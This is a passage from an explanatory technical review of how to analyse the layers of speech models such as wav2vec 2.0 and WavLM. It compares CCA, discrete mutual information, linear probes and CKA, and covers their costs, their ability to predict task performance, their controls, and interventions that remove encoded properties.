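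The flat curve is enough to judge whether a linear classifier can identify the word from most of data2vec's layers. The correlations show how far apart the words are relative to the variation within each word, and the extra distance may matter when recordings are noisier or the vocabulary is larger.

### What each method costs

The table gives Pasad's times, in seconds, for a single run on layer 1 of the smaller wav2vec 2.0. The GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, was an NVIDIA L40S. Discrete MI used 39 clusters for phones and 500 for words, the smallest cluster counts in the study.

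| Tool | Phones, CPU | Phones, GPU | Words, CPU | Words, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Discrete MI | 6.6 | 1.9 | 129.4 | 37.1 |
| Linear classifier | 10.9 | 1.8 | 85.2 | 1.7 |

On a CPU, PWCCA is about 8 times as fast as the linear classifier for phones and 20 times as fast for words. On a GPU, it is less than 3 times as fast for phones and no faster for words. Discrete MI is slower than the classifier for words on both processors.

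These times leave out tuning and repeated runs. Suppose a researcher analyses words in all 12 layers, uses nine splits of the data, and tries three learning rates for the classifier. At the speeds in the table, the classifier takes about 9 minutes on the GPU and nearly 8 hours on the CPU. PWCCA with fixed constants takes about 3.5 minutes on the GPU and 8 minutes on the CPU. But trying every combination of three values for each of PWCCA's two constants raises its GPU time to 31 minutes, more than three times that of the classifier.

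Pasad considers tuning essential for the classifier, but the constants in PWCCA hardly change the shape of its profile. It is therefore reasonable not to tune them when only the order of the layers matters. Even so, saving computation is a good reason to choose CCA mainly when no GPU is available or when there are very many models and properties to compare.

The times also don't reflect how much data each tool needs. Discrete MI used by far the most data because it fitted its clusters on large separate samples.

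Two other similarity measures, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, took less than 0.6 seconds for words on the CPU. CKA compares the relative distances between examples in two sets of vectors, and Procrustes distance measures how closely one set can match the other after a rotation. However, CKA never scored above 0.4 out of 1 for phones or words, and Procrustes distance gave scores near zero for sense vectors in every layer, so speed alone is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

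### Predicting performance on other tasks

A layer profile is more useful if it helps people choose a layer for practical work. Pasad tested whether it does with four tasks: speech recognition, phone recognition, and two tasks that classify what a speaker wants, such as turning on a light. For each task, Pasad trained a small prediction network on one layer at a time without changing the speech model.

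Across all six models, PWCCA and the linear probe tracked task performance better than discrete MI did. Layers from different models often had almost the same high probe accuracy but clearly different task performance, as we would expect if accuracy had reached its ceiling. PWCCA scores for words rose more steadily with performance, but PWCCA scores for phones tracked it less well, mainly because of data2vec.

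Discrete MI may have done badly partly because its chance level is high in samples of this size. The comparison doesn't show how discrete MI would do with a larger evaluation sample or a correction for chance.

Researchers often train a prediction network on a weighted sum of all the layers and learn the weights at the same time. These weights can be used to estimate how useful each layer is. In the thesis, they had a mean rank correlation of 0.66 with the performance of single layers over ten combinations of task and model. The correlation was 0.90 for CCA with word identity, which uses no information about the task.

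This is good evidence that CCA can help to choose a layer, but the learned weights are a weak baseline. If two layers carry the same information, training can divide the weight between them in any proportion, so a useful layer may get a small weight. The result also doesn't show that CCA predicts performance better than a linear probe. For the tasks about meaning, the best layer was always among the three with the highest CCA scores for words. For speech and phone recognition, it was only among the top six, which is half of a 12-layer network.

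Pasad recommends PWCCA as the most reliable tool but warns that the study covers only four tasks, with one prediction network for each. Task performance depends on how well that network trains. For example, speech recognition failed to converge on layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0, even though their CCA scores were a decent 0.6. Pasad left both layers out of the main comparison.

### How far "no classifier" holds

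CCA on labels is a linear discriminant analysis, so it also fits a classifier. Its solution is exact, so the result does not depend on an optimiser or a stopping rule, but memorisation remains a concern.

CCA can give a high score to a property that is fixed for each word even if the layer encodes only word identity. Suppose that all 499 canonical correlations between a layer and 500 one-hot words are 0.9. If the words are then divided at random into 45 groups, all 44 canonical correlations between the layer and the group labels will also be 0.9, because the layer predicts any assignment of numbers to words equally well. A high score for part of speech could arise in the same way, so CCA needs a control task as much as a linear probe does.

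Discrete MI comes closer to avoiding a classifier, since k-means never uses the labels. But it can still be high on a control task. If each cluster contains recordings of only one word, the cluster determines any label that is fixed for that word, including a random tag. Using more clusters makes this more likely, much as a larger hidden layer makes memorising easier for a probe.

### What a probe offers that the scores lack

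A probe's accuracy is easy to interpret. If a probe correctly identifies 97% of words in new recordings, a reader can compare that figure with guessing or with another system. A mean canonical correlation is harder to interpret by itself. In the example with 500 words, it was only 0.30 even though classification was almost perfect.

A researcher can also compare a linear probe with a more flexible one to see whether a representation contains information in nonlinear form. In the earlier example with four groups of points, where the label depended on the product of two coordinates, CCA and a linear probe would both find nothing, but a probe with a small hidden layer could find the relation.

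Perhaps the greatest advantage of a probe is that it gives a prediction for each item. It can show that a layer confuses "agree" with "degree" in one speaker's recordings and not in another's, or give a probability that a particular patch will succeed. CCA and discrete MI each give one score for a whole sample. A researcher can get predictions from CCA by choosing the word whose average is nearest after projection, or from discrete MI by choosing the most common label in a cluster, but must check those predictions on held-out data, as with a trained probe.

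## What a score does not show

A network that has only learned to tell words apart may have a layer that scores well on part of speech, even on held-out recordings and far above the score with shuffled labels. The score would still be correct, because it measures a statistical dependence between two sets of vectors, but researchers usually want to claim more than that about the network.

### Part of speech or word identity?

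Suppose a sample has 100 recordings each of "family" (always a noun), "agree" (always a verb) and "walk" (a noun in half of its recordings and a verb in the rest). If each word has its own cluster, the mutual information between cluster and part of speech is 0.67 bits out of a possible 1, even though the clusters reflect only word identity.

Conditional mutual information measures what the representation adds for someone who already knows the word:

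$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

Here Z is the word. In the example, knowing the word leaves 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, all of it from "walk". The clusters don't reduce this uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 0. It would be 0.33 bits if the noun "walk" and the verb "walk" fell in different clusters.

Partial CCA applies the same idea to correlations. The researcher uses linear regression to predict both the representation and the target from the control variable, subtracts the predictions, and runs CCA on the remainders. In terms of covariances, this means replacing $C_{xy}$ with

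$$C_{xy\cdot z}=C_{xy}-C_{xz}\,C_{zz}^{-1}\,C_{zy}$$

and adjusting $C_{xx}$ and $C_{yy}$ in the same way. If z is a one-hot vector for the word, the regression predicts the word's average, so the remainder is the difference between one recording of "light" and the average "light".

This control can't work with the part-of-speech vectors in Pasad's thesis. The vector for "light" is the same in every recording, so subtracting the word's average leaves only zeros to correlate. Testing for grammar beyond word identity requires a tag for each occurrence, and only words that occur with more than one tag, such as "light" and "walk", can contribute to the result. The same applies to conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how much a representation improves a trained probe's predictions beyond what the control variable allows.

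### Reconstructing a representation from several properties

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for several properties at once by reversing the direction of prediction. Their Encoding Probe is a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the representation from the properties. For speech models, it uses five groups of features:

| Group | Features |
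|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and MFCCs |
| Phonetics | the probability of each phone at that moment |
| Speaker | a one-hot vector |
| Syntax | part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's tree, word position, sentence length |
| Lexicon | 100-number fastText embeddings, which are the same wherever a word occurs |

Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 frames from speech models and 180,000 word pieces from text models such as BERT. They measured the unexplained variance, which is the share of a representation's variance that a regression on the features fails to predict on test data. They then removed one group of features, refit the regression and recorded how much the unexplained variance rose.

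If two groups overlap, removing one raises the unexplained variance only by the amount that the other cannot explain. Suppose that only syntax can explain 2% of the variance, only the lexicon can explain 5%, and either can explain another 10%. Removing syntax then raises the unexplained variance by 2 points, removing the lexicon by 5, and removing both by 17. This is why the study also removes groups in pairs.

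Removing either syntax or the lexicon raised the unexplained variance in BERT and in wav2vec 2.0, both before and after wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned for speech recognition. Removing the lexicon always raised it more. Both effects were larger in BERT than in either version of wav2vec 2.0, and fine-tuning increased both. Shen and colleagues conclude that lexical information does not fully explain why syntax can be predicted from these networks.

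The result is good evidence that the networks encode something that fastText embeddings don't capture linearly, but weaker evidence that they encode grammar beyond word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from the embeddings with only 62.8% accuracy, even though many words almost always have the same part of speech. The part-of-speech tag may therefore just add information about the word that the embedding lacks. One-hot word labels would be a stricter control. The syntax group also includes word position and sentence length, which a network could track without encoding any grammar.

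The sizes of the contributions are also hard to compare. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical embeddings to 25 numbers, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution in wav2vec 2.0, and with 10 numbers it kept about 29%. Part of the lexicon's advantage over syntax may therefore come from having more numbers. Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of one group's contribution across models more. Shuffling a group's values, which keeps the number of inputs the same, gave nearly the same curves as removing the group.

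### Directions with little variance

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers. From about layer 7 upwards, removing acoustics or phonetics hardly changed the unexplained variance, while removing speaker identity left nearly all of the variance unexplained. Yet a linear classifier could identify phones from the top layers much more accurately than by always guessing the most common phone. The phone information was in directions that accounted for very little of the variance.

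The plain mean of the canonical correlations gives every canonical direction equal weight, however little variance it has, because CCA ignores invertible linear changes. Kornblith and colleagues objected to this invariance in 2019 because the scale of a direction can matter. For instance, gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance. Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, add that inserting an invertible linear map between two layers can change what the network does.

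The next layer can learn weights that undo the scaling, so the choice of measure depends, as with SVCCA, on whether the researcher wants to know what is available in the representation or what is prominent in it. To find what is prominent, the researcher needs a measure that takes variance into account.

For this purpose, Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment, the CKA measure mentioned earlier. Its linear form is

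$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|C_{xy}\|_F^2}{\|C_{xx}\|_F\,\|C_{yy}\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA stays the same if a researcher rotates the vectors or multiplies them all by one number, but it changes if one direction is stretched more than another. In the earlier example with canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.2, where the mean was 0.55, CKA is only 0.03, because the well-correlated direction has so little variance.

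In Pasad's comparison, CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words and stayed below 0.2 for sense vectors. Its scores often followed a different curve across layers from those of CCA, discrete MI or both. Layers that did well on practical tasks had widely varying CKA scores, so it was hard to decide what counts as a high score.

Low CKA scores are partly a consequence of using one-hot labels. For K equally frequent classes, the formula simplifies to

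$$\mathrm{CKA}=s\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{K-1}},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here s is the share of the representation's variance that lies between classes, and the λs are the variances of its uncorrelated directions. D is an effective number of dimensions, which is small if a few directions have most of the variance. If D is 20, CKA for 500 words cannot exceed 0.20, even if all recordings of a word have the same representation. For 39 phones, the limit is 0.73. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that a network fails to distinguish the classes.

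Ding and colleagues suggested in 2021 that such measures should pass two tests. A measure should change when a representation changes in a way that affects what the network can do, and stay much the same when the change has no such effect. Pasad cites their finding that CKA was less sensitive than other measures, while Procrustes distance did well on both tests. But they were measuring similarity between networks, and Procrustes distance failed on Pasad's sense vectors. A measure that works well between two networks may therefore not work well for comparing a representation with labels or embeddings.

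CKA also has a problem with small samples. Thompson and colleagues note that its score for unrelated data approaches 1 when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. They used a modified version that leaves out each example's comparison with itself, which brings that score close to zero.

Neither CKA nor CCA with a plain mean can show whether individual coordinates are meaningful, because rotating the coordinates doesn't change either score. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual coordinates are meaningful in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the single most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference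 is small, but the original coordinates gave the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models, so CKA and CCA with a plain mean miss some structure in the coordinates.

### Information and accessibility

If $H^l$ is the complete set of vectors that layer l computes for a recording, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y;H^1)\ \ge\ I(Y;H^2)\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ I(Y;H^L)$$

This appears to conflict with every result in which the score rises from one layer to a later one. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT loses no information about a sentence. If so, all its layers would encode grammar equally well, and comparing them would be pointless.

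Xu and colleagues answered this kind of problem in 2020 with a different definition, usable information. It counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X),\qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{V}}E\left[-\log q(Y\mid X)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty left when the best predictor in the family has no access to X. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it includes only linear classifiers, usable information is the amount that the best linear classifier can extract.

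Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from layer to layer. In the earlier example of four groups at (±1, ±1), a linear classifier can use none of the 1 bit that the vector carries about the label. If the next layer outputs the product of the two coordinates, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear classifier can now use all of it.

CCA and discrete MI both limit how information can be extracted, because CCA uses only linear projections and discrete MI uses only cluster numbers. A rising profile therefore means that the information became easier to extract by the method used.

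Choi and colleagues keep the standard definition of mutual information and try to define what makes a representation good for a linear probe. For two equally frequent classes that a linear function separates by a margin d, they prove that the probe's estimate can come within $e^{-d}$ nats of the true mutual information. However, d is a gap in the function's output, so multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies d by ten. The bound distinguishes between separable representations only if something limits the size of the weights.

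Even by the standard definition, a single word's vector can gain information from neighbouring words, although the set of vectors for the whole recording gains none. For example, an early vector that depends only on sound cannot distinguish "new" from "knew", but the context in "a new book" and "I knew him" shows which word it is. With that context, the word's vector can gain up to 1 bit about which of the two words it is, if both are equally frequent.

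A rising word-level profile can reflect easier access, information from context, or both. To separate them, a researcher can compute the profile twice, as Choi and colleagues did, once with each word in its sentence and once with the word extracted from the audio and processed alone. The difference is an imperfect estimate of what context adds, because a network trained on continuous speech may also process isolated words less well.

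### Similar correlations, different distances

Pasad and colleagues found in 2024 that the smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM had similar canonical correlations with word identity but performed very differently on the acoustic word discrimination task described earlier. When the comparison used the cosine similarity of averaged vectors, WavLM was the best of the smaller models on audiobook speech and wav2vec 2.0 was the worst.

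Suppose that a representation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "agree" and −1 for "degree", and the second is 10 for one speaker and −10 for another. The cosine similarity is −0.98 between recordings of "agree" by different speakers, and 0.98 between "agree" and "degree" by the same speaker. Cosine similarity therefore groups the recordings by speaker, even though CCA with word labels uses the first coordinate and gives a correlation of 1.

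Pasad and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 spreads word information across time steps in a way that averaging and cosine similarity don't easily reveal. To test this, they replaced the averages with dynamic time warping, which matches the frames of two recordings in order to minimize the total distance between them while keeping the frames in sequence. All the models they tested did better, and the gap between them narrowed. wav2vec 2.0 gained the most and WavLM the least.

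They then trained a small recurrent network, which reads the frames in order, on one layer of each model. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every pair of recordings of the same word ranks above every pair of recordings of different words. Wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.93 and WavLM scored 0.95. This is good evidence that wav2vec 2.0 contains most of the information needed for the task. We can't tell exactly how much of the original gap training removed, because this test used telephone conversations and the time-warping test used audiobooks.

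Averaging probably didn't destroy much of the word information, since CCA correlations were high for the same kind of averaged vectors. The difference is more likely due to the distances between those vectors. But the CCA test used only 500 words and the audiobook test used about 5,000, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

CCA alone would be a poor basis for choosing a model whose vectors will be used without further training, for example to search recordings for a spoken word. A direct test of the distances between vectors, such as word discrimination, takes little additional work.

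### Whether the network uses the property

A network may preserve a property without relying on it. After fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 for speech recognition, Shen and colleagues could still identify speakers from its top layers more accurately than by always guessing the most common speaker. The network might use information about the speaker's voice to interpret unclear sounds, or fine-tuning might not have removed all of that information. CCA, discrete MI and the Encoding Probe cannot distinguish these possibilities because they only measure associations.

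An intervention changes the representation and measures the effect on the network's output. de Varda and colleagues describe two common kinds, in which researchers switch off selected units or add a vector that represents a feature. CCA can also supply directions to remove. Let A contain the weights of all the canonical projections with correlations above zero, scaled so that each projection has a variance of 1. For a centred representation x, the edited representation is

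$$x'=x-C_{xx}\,A\,A^\top x$$

The edited vectors have zero covariance with the target, so all the canonical correlations become 0. In the earlier example, the four spoken words were at (2, −4), (−4, 2), (4, −2) and (−2, 4), and the last two were "agree". Removing the projection that identifies "agree" moves the first and third words to (3, −3) and the other two to (−3, 3). Each of these two points now has one "agree" and one other word, so the vectors contain no information about the label.

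To test whether a speech recognition network uses speaker identity, a researcher can remove the directions that encode it from one layer, run the remaining layers and compare the word error rate with that of the unedited network. As a control, the researcher can remove the same number of directions with similar variance but no relation to the speaker. If removing the speaker directions raises the error rate much more than the control does, the network probably relies on them.

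Removing the directions for part of speech also removes some information about word identity, so a rise in errors could come from the loss of either. Errors could also rise if the edited vectors are unlike any that the network normally computes. If errors do not rise, the network may have recovered part of speech from other time steps or from a nonlinear relation that the edit left intact.

### Networks of different widths and training data

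In the population, adding coordinates to a representation can raise its canonical correlations with a target but never lower them. A layer with 1,024 coordinates therefore has more ways to correlate with the target than one with 768, apart from any difference in chance levels. The comparison is fair if the claim is about everything a wider network makes available, but a higher score doesn't show that the network represents the property more efficiently. Reducing both layers to the same number of high-variance directions makes the widths equal, but it ignores properties in the remaining directions.

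PWCCA scores tracked task performance across models of both widths, but less well for phones, mainly because of data2vec. Pasad suggests that data2vec may concentrate phone information in individual frames less than wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT do. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, a high phone score may not have the same practical value in every network.

The choice of recordings can also favour some networks. The CCA experiments used audiobooks from LibriSpeech, which was also the training data for the smaller versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. AV-HuBERT, which also learns from lip movements, was trained on videos of TED talks. In word discrimination, AV-HuBERT did better on telephone conversations than on audiobooks, and it beat all the smaller models on the conversations. The larger WavLM, whose training data included spontaneous speech, beat the smaller version on conversations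 but did worse on audiobooks.

HuBERT and WavLM did better than wav2vec 2.0 on both audiobooks and conversational speech, and the shapes of the layer profiles stayed much the same. The main exception was in another test, where Pasad and colleagues looked for word boundaries by measuring how abruptly the vectors changed. More than half of the larger WavLM's layers did far worse on conversational speech than on audiobooks, possibly because the researchers had tuned the method's settings on audiobooks.

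These experiments used distances between vectors, so they don't show how much the canonical correlations would change with different recordings. A researcher who wants to rank networks should repeat the CCA on a second kind of speech, preferably one that none of the networks was trained on.
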